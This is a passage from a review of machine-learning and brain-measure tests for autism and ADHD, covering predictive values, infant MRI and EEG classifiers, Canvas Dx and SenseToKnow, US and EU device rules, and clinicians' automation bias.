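The 2026 study *Fetal MRI reveals altered prenatal cortical surface area in fetuses later diagnosed* compared scans of 15 fetuses who later received an autism diagnosis with scans of 60 who developed typically. The cortical surface was about 7.7% smaller in the autism group, though the difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for image quality. A smaller surface before birth could be compatible with faster growth afterwards, but the study did not test whether that growth occurs.

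Researchers have retested one EEG finding more directly. *EEG hyper-connectivity in high-risk infants is associated with later autism* (Orekhova, Elsabbagh and colleagues, 2014) reported that, among infants with an autistic older sibling, those later diagnosed with autism had stronger connectivity at 14 months. *Functional EEG connectivity in infants associates with later restricted and repetitive behaviours* (Haartsen, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test in a new group of infants. It did not find the difference between diagnostic groups but did confirm a link between connectivity and later repetitive behaviour, according to the review *The Value of Brain Imaging and Electrophysiological Testing for Early Screening*.

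*EEG functional connectivity in infants at elevated familial likelihood for autism* pooled two other groups, totaling 182 babies, and found no significant association between connectivity at 6 or 12 months and autism. These studies used different measures from Bosl and colleagues, so they neither confirm nor refute that classifier, but they show that a promising difference between small groups of babies can easily fail to replicate.

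### From siblings to all babies

The table shows the expected results of using the classifier from Hazlett and colleagues on 10,000 siblings, of whom one in five is autistic, and on 10,000 babies from a population where 1 in 31 is autistic. It assumes that the classifier's true sensitivity is 88% and its true specificity is 95%, and uses the formula for positive predictive value given earlier.

| | Siblings | All babies |
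|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 2,000 | 323 |
| Autistic and flagged | 1,760 | 284 |
| Autistic and missed | 240 | 39 |
| Not autistic but flagged | 400 | 484 |
| Share of flagged babies who are autistic | 81% | 37% |
| Share of cleared babies who are autistic | 3.1% | 0.4% |

In the general population, a positive result would raise a baby's chance of being autistic from 3% to 37%, so nearly two in three positive results would be false alarms. That 37% is still well above the 20% chance that an autistic child's sibling has before any test. For a sibling, a negative result would lower the chance to about 3%, the same as for an untested baby in the general population.

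Small errors in the specificity can greatly change the share of flagged babies who are autistic. If the specificity were 90%, the bottom of its confidence interval, only 23% of babies flagged in the general population would be autistic. The six-month classifier raised no false alarms, but the confidence interval for its specificity starts at 90.8%, and at that value the share would also be 23%.

Hazlett and colleagues argue that their figures are probably conservative, because undiagnosed siblings have more developmental differences than typical children and are harder to tell apart from autistic ones. This is a reasonable point about specificity, but a national programme would also have to test the premature and ill babies whom the study excluded. The 1 in 31 figure counts children diagnosed by age eight, while the classifier has only been tested against diagnoses at age two, so it may miss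 more of the children whose autism becomes apparent later.

### Starting support before a diagnosis

The main argument for early prediction is that support could begin while the brain is developing fastest. *Parent-mediated early intervention in infants and toddlers at elevated likelihood for autism* (Conti, Ieri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which children who started a programme at 18 months made greater gains in language and daily living skills than those who started it at 27 months. But IBIS hopes to make predictions before 18 months.

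*Effect of Preemptive Intervention on Developmental Outcomes Among Infants Showing Early Signs* (Whitehouse, Varcin and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging trial of support before diagnosis. The trial included 103 babies in Australia, aged 9 to 14 months, who showed at least three of five early signs, such as making little eye contact or not responding to their name. Half the families received ten home visits over five months on top of usual care. A therapist filmed the parent and baby together, then used the clips to help the parent notice and respond to the baby's attempts to communicate.

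When the visits ended, the researchers' own assessments showed no difference between the groups. At age three, however, 7% of the children in the programme met the criteria for autism, compared with 21% of the others. The clinicians who made the diagnoses did not know which children had been in the programme.

These percentages correspond to 3 of 45 children and 9 of 44, so the result depends on very few diagnoses. If the programme had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and they adjusted for differences such as sex and early signs. The lower rate of diagnosis is promising, but a larger trial could easily show a smaller effect or none.

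An earlier trial tested the same programme in 54 siblings. *Parent-mediated intervention versus no intervention for infants at high risk of autism* estimates that the programme increased babies' attention to their parents by 0.29 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.86. By age three the children in the programme had shown milder signs of autism, but the programme had no significant effect on diagnosis.

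Conti and colleagues found 11 reports of trials in children with an average age of 18 months or less. Seven of the reports come from the same three trials, so there is less evidence than 11 separate trials would provide. They cite two earlier reviews that found no clear benefit for children's development, although the more recent one found a positive trend.

*Estimated Therapy Costs and Downstream Cost Consequences of iBASIS–Video Interaction* estimates that every dollar spent on the programme would save A$3.08 in disability support, and that the savings would cover the costs by the time a child is about five. These estimates rely on the Australian trial's results, so they are no more certain than those results.

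One trial chose babies by family history and the other by a checklist of behaviour; neither used brain scans. When Australian health workers used that checklist at 12, 18 and 24 months, 82% to 83% of the children they flagged turned out to be autistic, well above the 37% calculated above for MRI. The advantage of MRI would be an earlier answer, which would matter only if support helps more when it starts a few months sooner.

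A service could also offer support to every sibling without scanning anyone. Scanning 1,000 siblings twice would reduce the number of families offered support from 1,000 to 216, but would miss 24 autistic children. If each family received ten home visits, scanning would save about eight visits per baby scanned. Even if every scan worked, two MRI scans would have to cost less than about eight home visits to save money.

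Pruett and colleagues suggest that predictions at six months could first be used more modestly, to select babies for trials of new kinds of support. Such trials would need a comparison group that does not get the support. Otherwise, if the support prevented a diagnosis, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm.

### Failed scans, false alarms and false reassurance

Many scans of sleeping babies fail. In the study by Hazlett and colleagues, 69% of scans succeeded among siblings who later received a diagnosis and 78% among the other siblings. The researchers suspect that autistic babies have more trouble sleeping. Because scans fail more often for the children the test is meant to find, it will detect a smaller share of them in practice than its published sensitivity suggests.

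Only 34 of the 70 diagnosed siblings had the measurements the classifier needed. It correctly flagged 30 of them, or 43% of all 70. Some of the others had joined the study too late for a six-month scan, and a clinic that tested every sibling from the start would avoid that problem. But when a scan failed, the clinic would have to repeat it or leave the family without an answer.

Hazlett and colleagues warn that false predictions could harm children and families. Parents told that a healthy six-month-old will probably be autistic may worry for years and watch for signs in ordinary behaviour. No better test exists at that age, so a false alarm can't be corrected quickly.

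The classifier would also miss about one in eight autistic siblings. Parents or doctors who trusted the scan might then dismiss signs of autism when they appeared, delaying help. A clinic that offered the test would therefore need to keep checking the children it had cleared, which would reduce the savings from testing.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A few home visits that help parents understand their baby are unlikely to hurt a child who is not autistic, and the earlier trial of the Australian programme reported no harms. Intensive therapy or an entry in a medical record would be harder to justify when the prediction is wrong nearly two times in three. One of the researchers behind the programme writes in *Autism as emergent and transactional* that it aims to make parents more aware of how their baby differs and more responsive to it, rather than to change unwanted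 behaviour in the child.

Publicity can also mislead families about what a test can do. After an earlier EEG study by Bosl's team, many news outlets reported that scientists could detect autism in infancy, although the researchers had not claimed this. The commentary *Infant EEG activity as a biomarker for autism* called the findings "all too easy to misinterpret".

### Consent and the views of families

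Surveys suggest that many parents would want an early test even if it were inaccurate. *At the cross-roads of participatory research and biomarker discovery in autism* (Yusuf and Elsabbagh, 2015) describes an internet survey of 25 parents of autistic children, in which 80% would want a younger child tested for a higher chance of autism even if the test could neither confirm nor rule out a diagnosis. In interviews with 42 parents, 69% favoured genetic testing for autism. Those in favour thought that a test would help their children get support earlier.

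The groups are small, and with 25 people the true share could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. Both studies also asked about genetic tests, which a baby needs only once, whereas the method used by Hazlett and colleagues requires two brain scans during sleep. Parents who already have an autistic child may also feel differently from parents with no experience of autism, who would make up most of those offered a universal test.

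Yusuf and Elsabbagh found seven studies up to June 2014 that involved the autism community in research on biological tests. All seven involved parents but not autistic people. This is a serious gap, because the two groups may want different things from a test. Some advocacy groups have supported the search for a cure, while supporters of neurodiversity object to it because they regard autism as part of natural human variation. Yusuf and Elsabbagh expect a test to be much more controversial if people see it as a step towards a cure than if it helps families get timely support.

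Infants cannot consent to research, so parents consented for them in the IBIS and EEG studies. But a prediction of autism concerns the child's future and may stay on record into adulthood. As an adult, the child might be glad that support came early, or might have preferred that no prediction was made at six months. Parents can usually assume that their child would approve of a medical test that leads to effective treatment. That assumption is weaker here because the benefit is still uncertain.

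Parents also decide who may use the data. IBIS has removed names and other identifying details from its scans and placed them in a US government archive for other researchers to use. The families in the study by Bosl and colleagues allowed only researchers linked to two Boston laboratories to use the recordings, so the team cannot release them. The narrower consent gives families more control but makes it harder for outsiders to check the study's unusually high accuracy.

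Genetic research with a First Nations community in Canada offers one way to share data without giving up control. Under an approach called "DNA on loan", researchers discussed their priorities with the families first and kept them informed throughout. The families and their community decided whether the researchers could name them in the results. In a similar arrangement for infant scans, parents could lend the data to researchers, and the child could decide as an adult whether to continue the loan.

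## Canvas Dx and the rules for diagnostic software

Tests based on MRI or EEG compete with tests based on behaviour, which are usually cheaper and easier on the child. Canvas Dx, made by the Californian company Cognoa, is a useful comparison because it also uses machine learning but works from questionnaires and home videos instead of brain measurements. The FDA authorised it in June 2021 as an aid to diagnosing autism, eight years after it authorised NEBA for ADHD.

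### From home videos to a result

Canvas Dx is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent or clinician is worried about their development. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A parent answers about 20 questions in a phone app and uploads two short videos of the child at home. Trained analysts watch the videos and answer about 30 questions on what they see. The child's doctor answers about 15 more. The questions take the parent about 5 minutes, the doctor about 10 and the analysts about 11.

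The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It turns the answers into a score between 1 and 6, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*. A score above an upper cut-off is positive for autism, and a score below a lower cut-off is negative. If the score falls in between, the software gives no result, an outcome Cognoa now calls "indeterminate".

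### The original study

Cognoa tested the software at 14 US sites in 2019 and 2020. The study enrolled 711 children, but only 425 completed both the software's assessment and a specialist's, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites.

The reference standard was the majority view of up to three specialists. One examined the child, and a second reviewed the medical history and a video of the examination. In 79% of cases they agreed on whether the child was autistic, and a third specialist settled the rest. Nobody who supplied answers to the software saw its result.

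| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| All | 122 | 303 | 425 |

Canvas Dx gave no result for 290 children, or 68%. Of the children with a positive result, 81% were autistic (the positive predictive value; 95% confidence interval 70% to 89%). Of those with a negative result, 98% were not autistic (the negative predictive value; 91% to 100%).

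This was a harder test than most brain classifiers are given, because there was already concern about every child and 62% had a developmental or behavioural condition other than autism. All 15 children with a false positive had such a condition, and in a third of these cases one of the specialists had diagnosed autism.

In the study by Megerian and colleagues, a positive result was right for 51 of 58 boys (88%) and 12 of 20 girls (60%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The paper reports no difference in performance between the sexes because the confidence intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference. Much of the gap probably arises because a smaller proportion of the girls were autistic. A doctor should still put less trust in a girl's positive result than the overall rate of 81% would justify.

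The FDA's summary also compares an average age of 2.8 years in the study with a national average age at diagnosis of 4.3. According to Megerian and colleagues, 2.8 was the average only among children with a positive result. The study also enrolled only children under six, which kept its average low. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Canvas Dx leads to earlier diagnosis.

### What declining to answer does

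The published sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 78.9% exclude children who received no result. Counting those children, Canvas Dx identified 63 of the 122 autistic children (52%).

A test with three possible results needs three likelihood ratios:

likelihood ratio of a result = share of autistic children who get it ÷ share of other children who get it

In this study, the likelihood ratio was about 10 for a positive result, 0.6 for no result and 0.04 for a negative result. A child in the study had a 29% chance of being autistic before the test. A positive result raised that chance to 81%, a negative result lowered it to 2%, and a test that gave no result lowered it to 20%.

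Cognoa's cut-offs determine how often the software gives a positive or negative result. The company worked out minimum standards with the FDA, a positive predictive value above 65% and a negative predictive value above 85%, and chose cut-offs that met them in cross-validation. Moving the two cut-offs closer together would give more children a result, but the additional cases would be less clear-cut and their results would be wrong more often.

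Megerian and colleagues say that if the software could not withhold a result, its sensitivity would have been 51.6% and its specificity 18.5%. That calculation counts every missing result as a mistake. Tossing a coin for the 290 children without a result would have given a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%, so the paper's figures greatly understate how well the software would perform if it had to classify every child.

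Most children still need a full assessment because the device gives no result for them. In its 2021 announcement, the FDA listed a missing result among the device's risks because it can delay diagnosis. Megerian and colleagues argue that cutting specialist referrals by even a third could shorten waiting times significantly. This is plausible only if doctors and families accept the software's result without asking a specialist to confirm it, and the study did not test whether they would.

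Canvas Dx also gave no result for many children whom doctors find hard to diagnose, including 79 of the 106 with ADHD and 153 of the 244 with a language disorder. It gave no result for 26 of the 40 children without any condition (65%), barely below the overall rate, although Megerian and colleagues expect it to give results more often in groups with more typically developing children.

An MRI or EEG classifier could raise its accuracy in the same way, by giving a result only when its predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Readers therefore need to know what share of people received a result from each test before comparing the accuracy of two tests.

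### Results since authorisation

Researchers have since reported three sets of results from clinics. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, summarises an analysis of 254 children whose doctors had prescribed Canvas Dx. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) describes how primary care doctors in Missouri used Canvas Dx. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) describes its use in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC.

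| | Original study | 254 prescriptions | Sohl and colleagues | Resnik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 425 | 254 | 80 | 28 |
| Autistic | 29% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Got an answer | 32% | 63% | 53% | 79% |
| Positive results that were right | 63 of 78 | 110 of 119 | 40 of 40 | 16 of 17 |
| Negative results that were right | 56 of 57 | 40 of 41 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |

Among the 254 children, the positive predictive value was 92%, up from 81%, mainly because a larger share of them were autistic. The positive likelihood ratio was still about 10, so a positive result was about as informative as before.

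The software also gave a result about twice as often as in the original study. It gives results more often for autistic children, but at the original study's rates, the higher share of autistic children would have raised the overall result rate only to 39%. Changes to the cut-offs may explain much of the remaining increase, since Sohl and colleagues mention that Cognoa has adjusted them to reduce the number of missing results.

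All three comparisons are less independent than the original one. For the 254 prescriptions, the specialists judged the same questionnaires and videos that the software used and did not examine the child, so misleading answers from a parent could mislead both. In the other two studies, the clinicians who made the diagnosis also filled in one of the questionnaires. Those in Missouri saw the software's result before deciding, so their perfect agreement with it may partly reflect its influence.

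In the Missouri study, children received an autism diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolling, while the typical wait at nearby specialist centres was 180 to 264 days. However, the seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism themselves. They reached a diagnosis for all 80 children, including the 38 for whom Canvas Dx gave no result, so their training may account for most of the time saved. Only three of the seven agreed that the software saved them time overall.

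*Digital Health Technologies*, from the insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina, criticises the original study for missing data and says it is unclear whether doctors should use Canvas Dx to confirm autism, to rule it out or both.

### Eye tracking and a tablet game

Other companies and universities measure behaviour directly instead of asking people to describe it. EarliTec's test tracks a child's gaze with a camera. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* notes that the test is for children aged 16 to 30 months in specialist clinics, a narrower use than Canvas Dx's.

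Duke University researchers developed SenseToKnow, an app that needs only a tablet or phone. The child watches short videos and pops bubbles on the screen while software analyses the camera's recording and the child's touches. Duke Engineering's *Tablet-based AI App Measures Multiple Behavioral Indicators to Screen for Autism* reports a sensitivity of 87.8% in a study of 475 toddlers at routine check-ups, 49 of whom were later diagnosed with autism. The app also gives a confidence level for each result.

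Fierce Biotech's *Digital screening app correctly detects autism 88% of the time* gives a specificity of 80.8% and says that about 40% of the toddlers the app flagged were autistic, compared with 15% for the standard questionnaire. Combining the two raised the figure to 63.4%. The app's percentages match 43 correct flags, plus 63 false alarms among the 328 toddlers who had neither autism nor a developmental delay. They therefore seem to leave out the 98 toddlers who had a delay without autism, some of whom a screening test would probably flag too. If the app flagged these toddlers at the same rate as the 328, about 34% of all flagged toddlers would be autistic. A higher rate would lower that share.

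In a 2025 study of 620 toddlers whose caregivers ran the app at home, it performed about as well as established screening tests, according to ACAMH's *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*.

Co-occurring ADHD can delay an autism diagnosis. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, a 2026 study of the SenseToKnow app, cites research linking ADHD to later autism diagnoses in about a fifth of children, with average delays of 12 to 20 months. According to the Duke Center for Autism and Brain Development's *Screening App Identifies Autism-Associated Behaviors in Children With and Without Co-Occurring ADHD*, the researchers wanted to know whether the app measures autism specifically or developmental differences in general.

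They found that the app picked up autism-related behaviour in children aged 3 to 8 both with and without ADHD. This is encouraging, but a clinic also needs to know how often the app would wrongly flag a child with ADHD who is not autistic. The same paper describes earlier software trained on parents' answers to a national survey. That software easily separated children with either condition from typical children but was much worse at telling autism from ADHD. Princeton Engineering reported in August 2026 that the team had just finished a clinical study of SenseToKnow and hoped to submit the app to the FDA.

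### What MRI or EEG would have to add

Measuring the brain takes much more work than any of these. *Biomarker Acquisition and Quality Control for Multi-Site Studies* (Webb, Shic and colleagues, 2020) describes a US research project in which children aged 6 to 11 wore a net of 128 electrodes. The researchers planned 16 minutes of EEG recording, but with breaks it took 24 on average, plus the time to fit the net. An MRI scan takes even more work, and young children often have to be asleep for it.

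To be worth this, a scan or EEG would have to help where cheaper tests fail, as with the 290 children for whom Canvas Dx gave no result. One in five of them was autistic. For 65% of positive scans in this group to be correct, which is the FDA's minimum, the scan would need a likelihood ratio of at least 7.4. A test with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity would just achieve that. The autism classifier that Fuentes and Patterson tested on unseen ABIDE sites had a ratio of about 1.5, so a positive result would raise a child's chance of being autistic from 20% to 27%. Even that increase assumes the classifier works as well in toddlers as in the older people it was tested on, and that it adds information the questionnaires had not captured.

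Besides predicting autism in babies, a brain measure might help assess children Canvas Dx is not designed for, including those who are deaf or blind or have epilepsy or certain genetic conditions. But researchers often exclude these children from brain studies too, so there is little evidence that a scan would work better for them.

### Why US law treats a brain classifier as a device

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional, base them on medical information, and let the professional review the reasons for them independently. It also must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an EEG.

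An MRI or EEG classifier fails this last condition even if a clinician always makes the final decision. Treating it differently makes practical sense because a doctor can check a recommendation based on a rating scale against the child's answers, but nobody can tell by looking at 19,900 correlations whether the software weighted them sensibly.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026 and relaxed some of its other conditions. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. The exclusion of images and signals is in the law itself, so the guidance could not remove it, and brain classifiers are still devices.

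Diagnostic software can be regulated even if it uses no brain data. Canvas Dx analyses no scans, and people score its videos, but a doctor can't easily trace how its hundreds of decision trees reached a result. The FDA (2022) issued a final order placing autism diagnosis aids in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Manufacturers must test these products against a reference diagnosis, report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, and state on the label that the product cannot diagnose autism by itself. A later product of the same type can reach the market if its manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These rules cover software that interprets behaviour, so a company with a brain classifier might well have to apply for a new category.

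In April 2025 the FDA cleared a plan that lets Cognoa retrain Canvas Dx and change its cut-offs, within agreed limits, without a new application. Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* shows that the company submitted no new clinical tests for this clearance. Cognoa can use the plan to improve the software with data from ordinary use, but the 2021 figures may then no longer describe the version a doctor is using.

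No MRI or EEG classifier for autism or ADHD appears to have reached the US market since NEBA in 2013. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* mentions only two FDA-authorised diagnostic tools for autism, Canvas Dx and EarliTec's eye tracker, and neither measures brain activity. European products are harder to trace, because manufacturers did not have to register devices in the EU's public database, EUDAMED, until 2026.

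### EU device law and the AI Act

Unlike US law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, and is placed in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must therefore assess it before sale. The same rules apply whether the software analyses brain scans or questionnaires.

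Because AI diagnostic software needs that outside assessment, it is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The manufacturer must use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, keep records of how the system operates and state its accuracy. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee it properly, and the Act specifically mentions that this person should be aware of automation bias. A classifier trained mostly on men and boys from a few research centres might not meet the data requirement.

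The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed changing device law to remove medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. But the medical device regulation has applied since May 2021, so a company selling a brain classifier in the EU already needs clinical evidence that it works.

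### What clinical guidelines recommend

Doctors in England usually follow guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises against routine medical investigations when assessing a child for autism. A clinician who suspects epilepsy may still order an EEG to look for seizures. NICE also advises against routinely using brain imaging to diagnose autism in adults. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises against routine MRI and EEG for autistic children unless there is another medical reason for the test.

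NICE's ADHD guideline bases diagnosis on a full clinical and psychosocial assessment, a developmental and psychiatric history, and reports from people who know the person. It gives brain scans and EEG no role in diagnosis.

In 2024 NICE recommended QbTest as an option to help diagnose ADHD in people aged 6 to 17, alongside a clinical assessment. QbTest measures attention and impulsiveness with a computer task while a camera tracks the person's movements. It is designed to record restlessness and does so cheaply, whereas an EEG or MRI classifier may pick it up by accident.

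### EEG measures in drug trials

Regulators have been more receptive to EEG as a research tool. When people see a face, their EEG dips about 170 milliseconds later, a response called the N170. It tends to come later in autistic people. In November 2020 the European Medicines Agency issued a letter of support for using the timing of the N170 to predict how well autistic people without intellectual disability will manage socially in daily life (Seigneuret, 2025, *Advancing European paediatric research*). Its timing might also help researchers divide trial participants into more similar groups.

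A letter of support encourages researchers to collect more evidence but does not formally qualify a measure for use in trials. The FDA accepted the N170 into its own qualification programme in 2019, which was also a first step. A European trial of the drug arbaclofen in autistic children and adolescents has since included the N170 as an exploratory measure, so the trial's main conclusion did not depend on it.

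This use requires much less of an EEG than diagnosis does. Everyone in such a trial already has an autism diagnosis, so the N170 doesn't have to distinguish autism from ADHD or anxiety. Researchers can also compare averages across many people, so a modest difference is useful even when the groups overlap heavily. If the measure puts some participants in the wrong group, the trial is less likely to detect a benefit, but no child gets a wrong diagnosis.

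The measure has to be stable so that researchers can tell whether a change reflects the drug or day-to-day variation. Webb and colleagues describe a plan to test this by recording 200 autistic and 75 typically developing children three times over six months.

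## What clinicians do when software suggests a diagnosis

The FDA authorised NEBA and Canvas Dx only as aids, so a clinician still makes the diagnosis. This protects children only if clinicians give the software's result the right weight. Over-reliance means giving a result more weight than its accuracy warrants.

### How far a result should move a clinician

Suppose a clinician thinks a child is 50% likely to be autistic, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then receives a scan result. At the loose setting from the 2018 blind test, the classifier flagged 88.9% of autistic people and 50% of controls. The clinician should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

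odds after a positive result = 1 × (0.889 ÷ 0.5) = 1.78, a probability of 64%

odds after a negative result = 1 × (0.111 ÷ 0.5) = 0.22, a probability of 18%

A clinician who feels 90% sure after the positive result is treating a likelihood ratio of 1.8 as if it were 9.

Even 64% is too high if the software's result reflects something the clinician already knows. Suppose the child is a restless boy, and the clinician considered both facts when estimating a 50% probability. A classifier that partly detects sex and head movement will flag many restless boys, autistic or not. If it flags 90% of the autistic ones and 75% of the others, a positive result should raise this boy's probability only to 55%, and a negative one should lower it to 29%. If the classifier detects only what the clinician has already seen, the probability should stay at 50%. Published sensitivities and specificities don't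 show this overlap because they are averages over everyone tested.

Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss a problem that the software did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the software's design and how far users are held accountable.

### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

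The largest effects come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without AI. The table compares the two experiments by the readers' experience. The last two columns cover only scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

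| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced mammogram readers rated fewer than half the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to clinical practice because the AI system was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, after an initial series of cases that encouraged readers to trust them. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the gap in accuracy reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones.

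*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using a commercial AI product and its real mistakes. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less often with AI.

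False alarms from the AI did not have this effect. Among 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the AI's suspicion scores were 35% or lower and the number of readers raising a false alarm fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. For experienced readers, a cancer the AI misses seems more dangerous than a false mark, perhaps because nothing on the screen prompts them to look again.

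Similar errors occur outside radiology. In a US study, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. The overall effect of software therefore depends on how often its advice is good:

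net change = (share of good advice × gain) − (share of bad advice × loss)

With these figures, clinicians would need about four standard predictions for every biased one just to break even.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might therefore do as much harm as a mistaken classifier, although the classifier could repeat its mistake in every clinic that uses it.

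### Clinicians judging autism cases

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on autism. The researchers' software, ADIS, reads a child's clinical notes instead of a brain scan. It underlines sentences that match the diagnostic criteria and suggests whether the child is autistic. Each of 21 clinicians and trainees reviewed four real cases, two with ADIS and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The researchers included two cases that ADIS got wrong. The table shows how many decisions were correct.

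| | Still in training | Training complete |
|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 13 of 20 | 15 of 22 |
| ADIS right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| ADIS wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that the software can help inexperienced clinicians, but their results barely support this. Trainees were right 69% of the time with correct advice and 65% with no advice. The evidence that wrong advice misled them is more striking, but comes from only four decisions on two cases, which may have been unusually hard. In one case, three of the four trainees working without ADIS were right, while neither of the two who used it was. That child's notes even included, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism.

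Participants were somewhat more confident with ADIS (an average of 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 2) than without it (1.09), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were just as confident when ADIS was wrong, which could matter in a clinic because a confident clinician has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

The study is too small to show how often wrong advice would mislead autism clinicians. The imaging experiments give good reason to expect that it would mislead some of them, particularly the less experienced, but the percentages from those experiments don't apply to autism diagnosis. Radiologists look at the same image as the software, usually for a short time, whereas an autism clinician may have spent hours with the child and spoken to parents and teachers. This independent evidence could make a wrong scan result easier to reject.

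### Why autism and ADHD may be more exposed

But the scan result itself is much harder to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked and decide whether it is a tumour, but a child psychiatrist has nothing comparable to check, because no finding on a scan settles a diagnosis of autism or ADHD. No later biopsy will reveal a mistake either, so a clinician who accepts a wrong result may never learn that it was wrong and may keep trusting the software.

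Long waiting lists add pressure to accept a quick answer, because trusting a scan might save hours of assessment for each child. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts examined tissue samples with AI help. The experts abandoned a correct initial judgement after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the loss of accuracy worse.

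There is only weak evidence that a brain image also makes a result more persuasive. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people found a summary of research more convincing when it came with a brain image. Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people and concluded in 2013 that the image had little or no influence. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences about the brain made explanations seem better, but that adding brain images made no further difference.

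These experiments tested students and members of the public, not clinicians or worried parents. They suggest that the wording of a report deserves more attention than its pictures. A phrase such as "brain connectivity consistent with autism" could impress a family even without an image, and it would be equally true of many children who are not autistic.

### What a wrong result can do to a child

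If a clinic adopted the loose-setting classifier's answer for 100 referred children, half of them autistic, it would correctly diagnose 44 of the 50 autistic children and miss 6. It would also wrongly diagnose 25 of the 50 children who are not autistic.

For the 25, the main danger is that clinicians stop looking for another explanation. A child whose real problem is poor hearing, a language disorder or anxiety may go without help for it. With ADHD, a wrong diagnosis can also lead to stimulant medication, which can reduce appetite and disturb sleep. The label affects how adults see the child. For example, a teacher who expects autism may see ordinary shyness as a sign of it.

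The six missed children might leave without support, and their parents would have to persuade someone to assess them again and perhaps rejoin the waiting list. A negative brain scan could also make parents' concerns seem less credible, although it should only have lowered the probability that their child has the condition to 18%.

Even the 44 correct diagnoses could leave children worse off if the scan replaced the assessment, because two children with the same result may need completely different support. The clinic would need another way to find out what each child needs.

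### Whether clinicians lose their skills

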